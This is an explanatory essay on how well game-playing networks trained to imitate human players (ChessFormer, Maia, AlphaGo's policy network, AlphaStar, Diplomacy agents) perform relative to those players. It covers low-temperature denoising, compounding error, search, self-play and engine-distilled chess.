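Models that see only the text of the moves, not the board, can also be less reliable in unfamiliar positions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested such models, some of them trained on 16 million Lichess games, by searching for sequences of legal moves that would lead a model to answer with an illegal one. The Lichess models seemed surprisingly robust when games began in a familiar way, but the search succeeded much more often after each side had made 10, 20 or 30 random legal moves, and more so the stranger the position. A weakened engine is likely to produce strange positions too. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that versions of Stockfish with limited search chose the move a human had played only 33% to 41% of the time. ChessFormer may therefore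 be somewhat stronger against people than its results against Stockfish suggest.

The cleanest test would be to train the same network on games by much stronger players. If it still reached only 1500, the diversity of the data would not explain the result. Adam Karvonen, whose training code Zhang and colleagues adapted, had already run something close to this test. He trained a text model with 50 million adjustable numbers on Lichess games without such a low cap on player ratings, and estimated its rating at about 1300 after a day of training. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes ChessLLM, a language model that a different group trained on positions paired with Stockfish's preferred move. Stockfish is far stronger than any human, but ChessLLM's rating was only about 1530 in 100-game matches against Stockfish levels 0 to 2, even with ten samples for each move.

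These three estimates come from different methods, so their closeness may be partly luck. But they make it hard to attribute ChessFormer 1500's result to the players it learned from. A limit on how well the models can play explains the result at least as well as a lack of diversity does, and both may have contributed.

### Maia shows the same pattern

Zhang and colleagues write that their main inspiration for ChessFormer was Maia 1, an older model that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and consistently reached a rating of about 1500.

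McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and two colleagues built Maia to play like people rather than to win. They trained nine networks, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Unlike ChessFormer, Maia takes the board position as input. It plays the legal move it assigns the highest probability, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, and does not search. The team excluded the fastest games and any moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, so Maia's training data contain fewer random mistakes caused by time pressure. Zhang and colleagues describe no such filter for ChessFormer.

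In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues told Lichess users that each Maia plays above the rating range it was trained on. They compared playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Zhang and colleagues later developed this explanation into a theory.

Three of the nine networks play on Lichess as bots, so their ratings come from the same site as those of the players they learned from. In May 2024, maia1, the bot for the 1100 band, had a rating of 1432 in blitz (games of a few minutes) and higher ratings in the slower rapid and classical categories. In June 2024, maia5, the bot for the 1500 band, had ratings of about 1700 in rapid and 1637 in classical. That same month, maia9, the bot for the 1900 band, had ratings of 1782 in rapid and 1644 in blitz. Its blitz rating was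 1686 in April 2026.

| Bot | Players it learned from | Blitz | Rapid | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1432 | 1513 | 1582 |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | not shown | 1694–1705 | 1637 |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | 1644–1686 | 1782 | 1728 |

The Maia bot trained on the weakest players' games is rated at least 230 points above the top of its band in every category. The middle bot is above its band by about 100 points in rapid and 40 in classical. The top bot is more than 100 points below its band in all three categories, which contradicts the team's statement that every Maia plays above its level. The lowest and highest bands are 800 points apart, but the bots trained on them are only about 150 to 270 points apart.

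Maia repeats ChessFormer's result with a different kind of network, different data and mostly human opponents, which makes it the nearest thing to an independent replication. Blind play can't be the whole explanation for the ceiling, because Maia is given the board position and its advantage still disappears as the players get stronger.

One possible reason is that strong players owe more of their strength to calculation. A player rated 1900 may reject a natural move after looking three moves ahead and finding a problem. A network that picks a move in a single pass has to detect the problem from the position alone, and it may play the natural move when it can't. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did find that Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in 65% of positions, more often than either agrees with any version of Stockfish or with Leela, an engine that learned from self-play.

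The bots' ratings also have weaknesses. Lichess rates each category of game separately, and the same rating may not mean the same strength in each. People also choose whether to play a bot, and they can repeat a winning line against one that always gives the same reply. The Lichess bots use collections of prepared openings to prevent this, according to the Maia team's instructions as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, so the ratings do not measure the networks alone.

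These weaknesses also affect ChessFormer's rating, because Zhang and colleagues used the three Maia bots to rate Stockfish. The bots got their ratings from games against people, the Stockfish levels from games against the bots, and ChessFormer from games against Stockfish, with each step adding error. The published margins of error are 45 points for Stockfish levels 1 and 3 and 59 points for level 5, but they don't include the effect of the choice of category, which alone moves maia1's rating by 150 points. Level 5 is also so much stronger than the best bot that its rating depends on very one-sided games.

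If all this made ChessFormer's ratings 100 points too high, ChessFormer 1000 would still be at least 350 points above its cap, so its success seems secure. ChessFormer 1300 would be about 100 points above its cap, which is less convincing. If the ratings were instead 100 points too low, ChessFormer 1500 would be above its cap, so its failure is the least certain of the three results.

### Mistakes that players share

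Low temperatures remove only mistakes that vary from player to player. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a 2025 follow-up by some of the same researchers, lists uncorrelated errors as the condition for gaining skill by denoising. It relies on controlled experiments and leaves more realistic settings to future work. Research on predicting human blunders gives some idea of how far chess players' errors meet this condition.

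McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg define a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They trained a network to predict whether a player was about to make one, and tested it on 18 million moves, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had details such as the players' ratings and remaining time. In a second test, a larger network predicted whether more than a tenth of the players who reached a position had blundered there. It was right 76.9% of the time on positions that had occurred more than 10 times.

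The board helps predict blunders, so some positions are evidently much more dangerous than others. Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), using an exact standard of error. They studied positions with only a few pieces, which computers have completely solved. A lookup table called a tablebase gives the result of each position with perfect play, and they counted a move as an error only if it worsened that result. Amateurs erred often in these positions, and even the best players in the world sometimes did. The difficulty of the position predicted errors much better than the player's skill or the time available.

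Players may go wrong in a dangerous position in many different ways, so such a position is not necessarily a trap. Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen open to capture, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time.

Maia plays the move it predicts, so it would make the same terrible blunder in each of those cases. In the rest, just under three quarters, it would play a different move, though that move may also be bad. By this rough measure, playing the most likely move removes all but about a quarter of the worst individual blunders. That is enough denoising to raise a weak player's imitator by hundreds of rating points while still leaving it blundering in recognizably human ways.

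*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested Maia for biases that earlier work had documented in human players. It compared Maia's choices with Leela's and found that Maia had a clear bias toward "brutal" moves, such as captures and checks, over quieter ones. Maia also made fewer moves on the edges of the board than Leela, as people tend to do, but it showed no particular bias against retreating. The Maia Chess team likewise writes on the project's website that Maia shows common human biases and makes many of the same mistakes.

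Later versions of Maia can be used to study more directly the errors that weak players share and that a model imitating them repeats. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one, trained on 169 million games, that takes the players' ratings as an input. Researchers can therefore compare the moves it predicts for weaker and stronger players in the same position. In *Playing Dumb* (2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2's most likely move is a blunder at the lowest skill setting but is Stockfish's best move at higher settings.

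In a large sample of these positions, Maia-2 chose the best move 14% of the time when set to ratings below 1200, 62% at 1400 to 1599 and 89% at 1800 to 1999. Jiao and colleagues selected the positions because they show such a change, so the figures don't measure how common traps are in ordinary games, but there are enough examples to show that they are not isolated cases.

Jiao and colleagues also tested whether Maia-2's network represents the danger when it plays a bad move at low skill settings. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as an attack on a particular piece, from the network's internal numbers. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, with little difference between skill settings. The researchers then retrained only the network's final layer to give the best move. In the lowest skill band, its success rate on new positions rose from 14% to 83%.

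The network therefore holds much of the information it needs to find the right move even when it predicts the wrong one because it was trained to predict what weak players do. However, the retraining used the correct moves as its target, and a pure imitator cannot identify those moves. Maia-2 also learned from players of all strengths, so it may have picked up the relevant concepts from stronger players, whose games were not in ChessFormer 1000's training data.

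Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced the newest version, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. Its network has little in common with Zhang and colleagues' ChessFormer except the name. On a set of 884,049 positions from human games, Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of the moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. The improvement means that some of what the earlier networks failed to predict was regular behavior, not noise. It does not imply stronger play, because if any of those regularities are bad habits, a better imitator will copy them more faithfully.

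### Crowds that vote during a game

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the voting idea with a beginner who always plays the move that an audience of 1000-rated players shouts loudest, and who thereby gives a 1400-rated player a hard game.

People have tried this on a much larger scale. In 1999, world champion Garry Kasparov played a single game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people. The team had a day to vote on each of its moves and played the most popular choice. Kasparov won with difficulty after four months and 62 moves. In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, played about 143,000 people on Chess.com under similar rules. The game was freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorized openings are of little use. The crowd forced a draw after 32 moves by repeating the position.

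For comparison, a player rated 1,300 points below their opponent is expected to score about one point in 1,800 games under the Elo formula. If most voters were ordinary club or online players, the crowds did far better than their typical member could have.

However, these games are poor evidence for denoising because the votes were not independent. In 1999, four young players acted as official advisers, and the American Irina Krush's analysis steered much of the World's play. Participants discussed variations on a public forum, and many used chess programs. In 2025, engines were far stronger than any human, and voters had a day for each move, so the organizers could hardly have kept all of them from consulting one. A few people with strong analysis, their own or an engine's, could decide the vote by persuading everyone else. The players whose games trained ChessFormer could not influence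 one another this way, because each chose a move alone, usually within seconds or minutes, and the record kept only the move. The crowd games show what voting and shared analysis can achieve together, but there is no way to tell how much the voting contributed.

### Does denoising produce anything new?

Zhang and colleagues write that denoising offers no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions beyond the ability of a human expert, or that low temperatures lead to new abstract reasoning. ChessFormer 1000 mostly plays moves that it predicts players rated below 1000 would make, but it plays the sensible ones much more consistently than they do. No such player could be that consistent for a whole game, though a good human player would learn little from the model's play.

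The political scientist Henry Farrell discusses the experiment in *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, in his newsletter Programmable Mutter. He argues that it does not show artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the board. He reads the result as support for a view he already held, and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for that reason. He sees generative models less as individual minds than as a new means of organizing human knowledge. On this view, ChessFormer draws on what many mediocre players collectively know, which is more than any one of them knows.

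In the experiment, the gain disappeared once the training data included average players, though the models may not have been capable of stronger play. Farrell overstates this result when he says that the model failed to improve on "really good" players, since a rating of 1500 is slightly below the Lichess average. He also regards imitating a majority vote as only a beginning, and asks whether other models could extract knowledge from a crowd in more complex ways.

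A commenter on the essay worried that such models give better access to the prevailing opinion, which has often been wrong, and argued that part of intelligence is knowing when to reject it. The commenter doubted that a higher temperature would help, because in chess it would bring back blunders along with the rare good moves that most players miss.

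## What happens when the demonstrators are strong?

ChessFormer stopped outperforming the players it learned from once its training data included average players, and the Maia bot that learned from players rated 1900 was weaker than they were. If a low temperature mainly removes careless mistakes, networks that copy experts should gain less from it and may play worse than those experts. Between 2014 and 2019, several research teams built such networks for the board game Go, the video game StarCraft II and the strategy game Diplomacy. Most were a step toward a stronger program, and other methods have long since surpassed them all, but they are still useful evidence of what copying skilled players achieves by itself.

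### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. Amateur ranks count down from about 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. On KGS, the online server that supplied most of the training games, the top rank is 9 dan. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, equate a gap of one dan rank on KGS with roughly 230 Elo points, which gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning.

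Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained one network on 81,000 professional games and another on 86,000 games between high-ranked KGS players. On games held back from training, the networks predicted 41.1% of the professionals' moves and 44.4% of the KGS players' moves. Both won at least 85% of their games against GNU Go, an older program, but only 14% and 12% against Fuego, a stronger program that searches. Clark and Storkey estimated the networks' strength at 4 to 5 kyu, which usually takes a person years of study to reach but is far below the demonstrators' level.

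The estimate depends on GNU Go's rank, which is uncertain. Clark and Storkey put it at 6 to 8 kyu, and Silver and colleagues list it at 5 kyu. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) puts it at about 11 kyu and describes a later network that predicted 47% of moves and beat 10-kyu amateurs. An error of a few ranks would not change the conclusion.

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a deeper network and 160,000 games. They call the games professional in the abstract, but refer to KGS players of varying rank when describing the data. The network predicted 55% of moves. A team member ranked 6-dan amateur predicted 52% of the moves in a sample, with a margin of about 6 points. The network was therefore about as good as a strong player at predicting strong players' moves.

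It did not play as well as one. It won 97% of its games against GNU Go but only 11% against Pachi, a search program that simulated 100,000 continuations per move. Silver and colleagues give Pachi's rank as 2 dan. An 11% score corresponds to an Elo deficit of about 360 points, which puts the network at around 1 kyu or 1 dan.

Maddison and colleagues also gave the network the rank of the player whose move it had to predict, so they could later choose which rank it imitated. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of games when imitating 1-dan players, 60% for 5 dan and 68% for 9 dan. The difference between 49% and 68% is about 135 Elo points. Among people, eight dan ranks are worth about 1,800 points, at 230 points per rank. The network therefore reproduced less than a tenth of the difference in strength between its weakest and strongest demonstrators. Maia's bots also differ less in strength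 than the players they imitate, but the effect is milder.

Silver and colleagues trained a policy network on games by KGS players ranked 6 to 9 dan, and it predicted up to 57% of their moves. The network was part of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. In a tournament between programs, the network without search earned a rating of 1517, which corresponds to about 3 or 4 dan. Pachi was rated 1298, and Crazy Stone, a 6-dan program, was rated 1929.

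Other results in the same paper imply a lower figure. A version of the network improved by self-play beat Pachi in 85% of games and the original network in more than 80%. The original should therefore be at most about 60 points stronger than Pachi, or a little above 2 dan. The improved version picked moves by sampling, which may explain part of the difference. By either estimate, AlphaGo's network was weaker than the lowest-ranked players whose games it learned from.

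Better prediction improved play. When Silver and colleagues enlarged their network, its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 55.9%, and its score against the standard version rose from 36% to 67%. A small gain in average accuracy can accompany a large gain in strength because one mispredicted move may decide a game. Prediction rates are a less reliable guide to strength when networks learn from different players. Clark and Storkey's network trained on professional games predicted fewer moves correctly than their KGS network but played slightly better.

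In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a more modern network on KGS games to compare it with AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play. The human-trained network predicted 60.4% of KGS moves and 54.3% of professional moves. The team tested its playing strength with search, so the results do not show how well it would have played without search.

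### StarCraft II and Diplomacy

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and they see only the parts of the map near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar. Its first stage, AlphaStar Supervised, learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the ranking. The team then trained it further on games won by players with ratings above 6,200, who are among the best in the world. An action in StarCraft combines a command, the units that carry it out, a target and a delay, so there is no single prediction rate comparable to those in Go.

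AlphaStar Supervised reached a rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players. The minimum player rating for its main training set was 3,500, so it was better than its weakest demonstrators. But it was still about 2,500 points below the players whose wins it was trained on last.

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Players normally negotiate before each turn, but Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied the version without messages in *No-Press Diplomacy: Modeling Multi-Agent Gameplay*. They trained a network on about 150,000 games from an online site, whose players ranged widely in skill. The network correctly predicted about 61% of orders to individual units when given the player's preceding orders for that turn, but it got a player's complete set of orders right less than a quarter of the time.

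The network won about 29% of games against six copies of Albert, the strongest hand-written program. Seven equal players would each win at most one game in seven, or 14%. The result was a clear advance on earlier programs, but it doesn't show how the network compared with the people it imitated.

| Imitator | Demonstrators | Moves predicted | Strength without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer Go networks (2014) | Professionals; strong KGS amateurs | 41%; 44% | About 4–5 kyu, far below |
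| 12-layer Go network (2014) | KGS players of varying rank | 55% | About 1 kyu to 1 dan, below the best |
| AlphaGo's policy network (2016) | KGS 6–9 dan | 57% | About 2–4 dan, below all |
| Comparison network for AlphaGo Zero (2017) | KGS amateurs | 60% | Tested with search |
| AlphaStar Supervised (2019) | Top 22% of players, then the very best | Not comparable | Top 16%, above the weakest only |
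| Diplomacy network (2019) | Online players of mixed skill | 61% of single orders | Above hand-written programs |

### Small errors and unfamiliar positions

Suppose an imitator finds a sound move 99% of the time. Its chance of playing 40 moves in a chess game without a mistake is $0.99^{40}$, or 67%. Silver and colleagues say a typical game of Go lasts about 150 moves. Each player makes about 75 of them, which lowers the chance to 47%. Not every mistake loses a game, but stronger opponents punish more of them.

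The calculation assumes that every move carries the same risk, so it leaves out compounding errors. Clark and Storkey anticipated that the network and its opponents would both play moves that professionals would not, and that the network might not play well in the resulting positions. They therefore left the most recent moves out of the network's input. Otherwise it might have learned to play near the last stone, which helps only if a strong player placed that stone there for a reason.

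Maddison and colleagues did include recent moves, and their network was much stronger. But it was also larger, so the comparison doesn't show whether including recent moves helps or hurts.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed compounding errors mathematically in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let $T$ be the number of decisions, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average chance that the imitator departs from the expert in a situation the expert would reach. Each decision can cost between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the imitator never recovers from its first error and pays the full cost at every later step. The chance of a first error, added up over all steps, is at most $T\varepsilon$, and the cost after it is at most $T$, so

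$$\text{extra cost}\le T^2\varepsilon$$

With 40 decisions and a 1% error rate, the bound is 16 out of a possible 40. If the imitator could always recover immediately, the expected loss would be $T\varepsilon$, or 0.4. A car that drifts off the road comes close to the worst case if it stays there, and close to the best if the driver can steer back.

In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator acts for itself, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches, and the training program adds those answers to the data. This requires an expert who can still answer questions, so a fixed record of old games is not enough.

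Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra revised this pessimistic picture in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They studied behavioural cloning with the usual cross-entropy loss. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's shortfall is at most on the order of

$$R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of recorded games, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could learn, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the game doesn't appear in the guarantee.

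Part of the difference comes from how the two analyses count mistakes. In chess or Go, a player can lose each game only once, however many bad moves follow the first, so $R$ is 1 regardless of the game's length. The rest comes from learning, because a longer game gives the imitator more chances to err, but each recorded game also contains more examples. If one policy applies at every stage, these effects cancel out, and the error rate per move falls as games get longer. If every stage needs a separate policy, there is more to learn and the advantage disappears. For experts who vary their choices, the guarantee is weaker, and the imitator's shortfall can shrink more slowly as more games are recorded.

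The result suggests that compounding error may come from a lack of data or of a suitable model, and so may be avoidable in imitation. But it assumes that the expert's policy is one the model can learn. It also only limits how far an imitator falls below its expert, and doesn't show whether the imitator could do better.

An imitator may still learn little about handling blunders from strong players' games. Experts rarely leave a large group of stones undefended, so their games contain few examples of how to take advantage of that mistake or recover from it, while weak players' games contain many.

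### A single pass instead of minutes of thought

AlphaGo's policy network took about 5 milliseconds to choose a move. A person with one hour for a 75-move game has an average of 48 seconds per move, nearly 10,000 times as long. Like Maia, the network has to match the results of a strong player's calculation without looking ahead.

This works for many moves, because experienced players also recognize good shapes at a glance. It is harder when the right move depends on a long calculation. In Go, a ladder is a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group, and a single stone on the far side of the board can decide the result. People learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. Maddison and colleagues, and later the AlphaGo team, calculated whether each possible ladder would succeed and gave their networks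 the result as an input. These networks therefore relied on a little search even when they played "without search".

Maddison and colleagues also noticed that their network sometimes misjudged whether large groups of stones would survive, which often requires calculation across the whole board. Deeper networks did better. With the same number of filters (pattern detectors) in each layer, a three-layer network predicted 48% of moves and beat GNU Go in 62% of games, while a twelve-layer one predicted 55% and won 97%. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so more layers allow more steps of reasoning in a single pass. But larger networks can also store more patterns, so the improvement doesn't prove that the extra steps were responsible.

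A network can play better in a single pass, without search, than the imitators do. The final AlphaGo Zero network, playing without search, reached a rating of 3,055 on a scale tied to the one that gave AlphaGo's human-trained network 1,517. Some of that gap comes from a larger and better-designed network. Even so, a network can play at a professional level without looking ahead if it is trained on the right targets. Human moves are poor targets because they show the result of a calculation in one position but not how to work out the result in the next.

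### Errors that strong players share

Experts train together, read the same books and study each other's games. They make fewer careless mistakes, and a larger share of their errors comes from beliefs that most of them hold. Sampling from the model at a low temperature cannot remove these shared errors.

Go shows unusually clearly what strong players can miss, because stronger programs arrived later. Players had worked out *joseki*, corner sequences they considered fair to both sides, over centuries. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of them during training, then came to favor variations that professionals had not known. A network trained on the human record would have been unlikely to favor sequences that weren't in it.

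Professionals' later play suggests that some of their habitual sequences were mistakes, although a program's preference for other moves doesn't prove it. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of the moves improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared, and new moves became more common and better. If professionals' errors had been only random slips, seeing a stronger program's games should not have helped them this much.

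Strong players still often disagree. The 6-dan member of the Maddison team failed to predict almost half of the moves in his sample. But much of this disagreement may be harmless, as in chess. An experiment with the AlphaGo network suggests that the network's own inconsistency also did little harm to its play. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what the position means, but the network gave slightly different probabilities for each of the eight views. Averaging them raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 57.0%, while its score against the standard network rose only from 67% to 69%.

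### When predictable play loses

In chess and Go, a perfect player could always play the same move in a given position without doing any worse. But in games where players act simultaneously or hide information, even a perfect player must be unpredictable. Lowering the temperature makes a model's play more predictable, so in these games it can turn a good policy into a very bad one.

If the demonstrators play rock 34% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 33%, an imitator that samples from these probabilities is almost impossible to exploit. An opponent who always plays paper wins 34% of the rounds and loses 33%, a net gain of one round in a hundred. At a temperature of 0.1, the imitator plays rock 40% of the time, and the same opponent gains about ten rounds in a hundred. At a temperature near zero, the imitator always plays rock and the opponent wins every round, even though rock's lead of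 one percentage point could easily be due to chance in the sample.

Sampling from the demonstrators' average can even be an advantage against an opponent who adapts. If one demonstrator always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, an opponent who has studied any of them will beat that player every time. An imitator that samples from their average plays each move a third of the time and breaks even on average against everyone. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof that sampling cannot beat the best demonstrator, which assumes that each move has a fixed reward. Against an opponent who adapts, the reward for rock depends on how often the player chooses it.

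StarCraft players face this problem when they choose an opening. An early attack beats a player who invests in the economy, but fails against one who has prepared defenses. The AlphaStar team preserved variety by giving the network a summary of the strategy each recorded player followed, including the order of the first buildings and units. They could then have it play different strategies instead of always the most common one.

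Opponents can exploit fixed habits in chess and Go too, since no existing player is perfect. This is why the Maia bots use prepared openings. A rating from a few hundred games against opponents who are unaware of the habits will not reveal this weakness.

### Search on top of imitation

Search lets an imitator do some of the calculation that its demonstrators did in their heads. Most of the Go programs use Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of promising moves until it reaches a position it has not examined. It estimates who is winning there, then uses the estimate to update its rating of every move along the line. After thousands of repetitions, it plays the move it has examined most often.

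The imitation policy decides where the program looks first. In AlphaGo, each move receives a bonus proportional to

$$\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy network gives to move $a$ in position $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. A move that experts often play gets early attention, but the bonus shrinks with each visit. If the continuations turn out badly, the search moves on to something else.

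Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with different parts removed. One version combined the policy network with rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end. Both the policy network and the faster policy that played the rollouts had learned from human moves, without self-play training. This version's rating was 2416, compared with 1517 for the policy network alone.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
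|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 1517 |
| Policy network, search and value network | 2177 |
| Policy network, search and rollouts | 2416 |
| All of these together | 2890 |

A gain of 899 points equals almost four dan ranks. Measured from Crazy Stone's 6 dan, it brings the program to around 8 dan, which is within its demonstrators' range. Imitated knowledge that had earlier produced a player weaker than all the demonstrators now produced one at about their level, because the program could use the rules of the game to test candidate moves. The value network, which had learned from self-play games to estimate the winner directly, added another 474 points.

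Maddison and colleagues found a similar effect on a smaller scale. With 10,000 simulations per move, their network with search won 68% of games against the same network without search, and with 100,000 it won 87%.

AlphaGo played better when its search used the policy trained on human games than when it used the version improved by self-play, even though the self-play version was stronger on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had concentrated the network on a single best move. Variety helps because a search can correct the policy's mistaken first choice only if it also explores other moves.

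Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked how to gain strength from search without losing the resemblance to human play. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, they penalize a policy for moving away from the imitator. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $p(a)$ is the imitator's probability for move $a$, $Q(a)$ is the value that search gives the move, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise for a single decision is

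$$\pi(a)\propto p(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

A large $\lambda$ leaves the imitator almost unchanged, while a small one makes the program follow the search.

In the earlier trap example, 55% of players fall into the trap, 30% find the right move, and the rest make other mistakes. Suppose search estimates a 60% chance of winning after the right move and 20% after any other. With $\lambda = 1$, the program plays the right move 39% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it does so 76% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.1$, 96%. Lowering the temperature made the imitator play this position worse, because its only information was that the trap was popular. Search can correct a shared error because it adds information about what happens next.

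In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues found that adding search to an imitation policy made it stronger and better at predicting human moves. This is good evidence that some of the moves that imitation alone had failed to predict came from human calculation. In Diplomacy, their method predicted human orders as well as plain imitation did and played much better.

Gray, Lerer and colleagues had already added search to a Diplomacy imitator in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020). Their program takes likely sets of orders for all seven players from the imitator and estimates how each combination would turn out. It then adjusts the players' choices until no player would gain much by switching. It searches only one turn ahead and assumes that everyone will play as the imitator predicts after that. In anonymous games on a popular website, the program ranked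 in the top 2% of players.

### What self-play added

Self-play trains a model to win rather than to predict what an expert would do. The AlphaGo team began with the human-trained policy and had it play about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, which took one day. Training made moves from games it won more likely and moves from games it lost less likely. The new policy beat the human-trained one in more than 80% of games, an improvement of about one dan rank without any search.

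AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It started with random moves, used search to find better ones, trained its network to predict the search's choices and the winner, and then searched again with the improved network. Within 24 hours, it had overtaken the comparison player, whose network was trained on human games. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

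Its network predicted only 49.0% of professional moves at that point, compared with 54.3% for the human-trained network. Within human records, better prediction had gone with better play, but this stopped being true past a certain level, because a player who improves on the professionals has to choose different moves from them in some positions.

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, 2,130 points higher than its network without search. It beat AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games, by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-designed inputs, which AlphaGo Zero did not, so the result does not prove that the human games held Master back.

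In StarCraft, self-play raised AlphaStar from the top 16% of players to the top 0.2%. Its final ratings were between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played. Because StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, the team trained a league of agents instead of a single agent playing against itself. Some agents in the league were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The team also penalized the main agents for moving too far from the human-trained policy, to preserve strategies that people use. Other researchers have since trained StarCraft agents from recorded games alone, with methods that account for who won.

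Self-play without such specialists can leave serious gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a self-taught Go program much stronger than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by getting KataGo to misjudge a large group of stones arranged in a ring. The attacker is otherwise a weak player, and people can learn the same trick.

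Self-play worked less well in Diplomacy because the game requires cooperation among seven players, so a good move depends partly on what the others expect. When Paquette and colleagues continued training their imitator by self-play, it hardly improved. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues later trained agents without any human games (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). These agents were very strong in a two-player version, but in the full game they developed their own conventions and did poorly among players who followed human ones.

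The next generation of agents combined imitation with self-play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent through self-play, with a penalty for departing from a policy that imitated human players. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the agent had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Cicero, which Meta introduced the same year, added a language model for negotiation. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents in 40 games of an online league. Cicero still relied on records of human games to predict what its opponents would do.

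## What does grandmaster-level chess without search show?

AlphaGo Zero's network could play strong Go without looking ahead because it had learned from the results of a search, not from human moves. A team at Google DeepMind tried something similar in chess, training a network on answers from an existing engine. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, without search, the network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people, a level the paper describes as grandmaster.

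The network learned from Stockfish and is much weaker than Stockfish. Its training positions came from 10 million games between Lichess users, but it never learned to predict the moves those users played, so the result doesn't show that an imitator of ordinary online players can become a grandmaster.

### Positions from people, answers from an engine

Ruoss and colleagues took every position from the 10 million games and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million. They then had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, or about 29 per position, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years. The resulting dataset is called ChessBench.

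Stockfish normally gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted a score of $c$ centipawns to a winning chance with a formula that Lichess uses:

$$\text{win\%}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn gives 59%, and an advantage of nine pawns, roughly a queen, gives 96%.

The largest network has 270 million adjustable numbers. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. Its input is a description of the position together with one possible move. It divides the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 equal ranges and outputs a probability that Stockfish's evaluation of the move falls in each one. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, calculates the average evaluation that the network expects, and plays the move with the highest average:

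$$\hat Q(s,a)=\sum_{z} z\,P(z\mid s,a)$$

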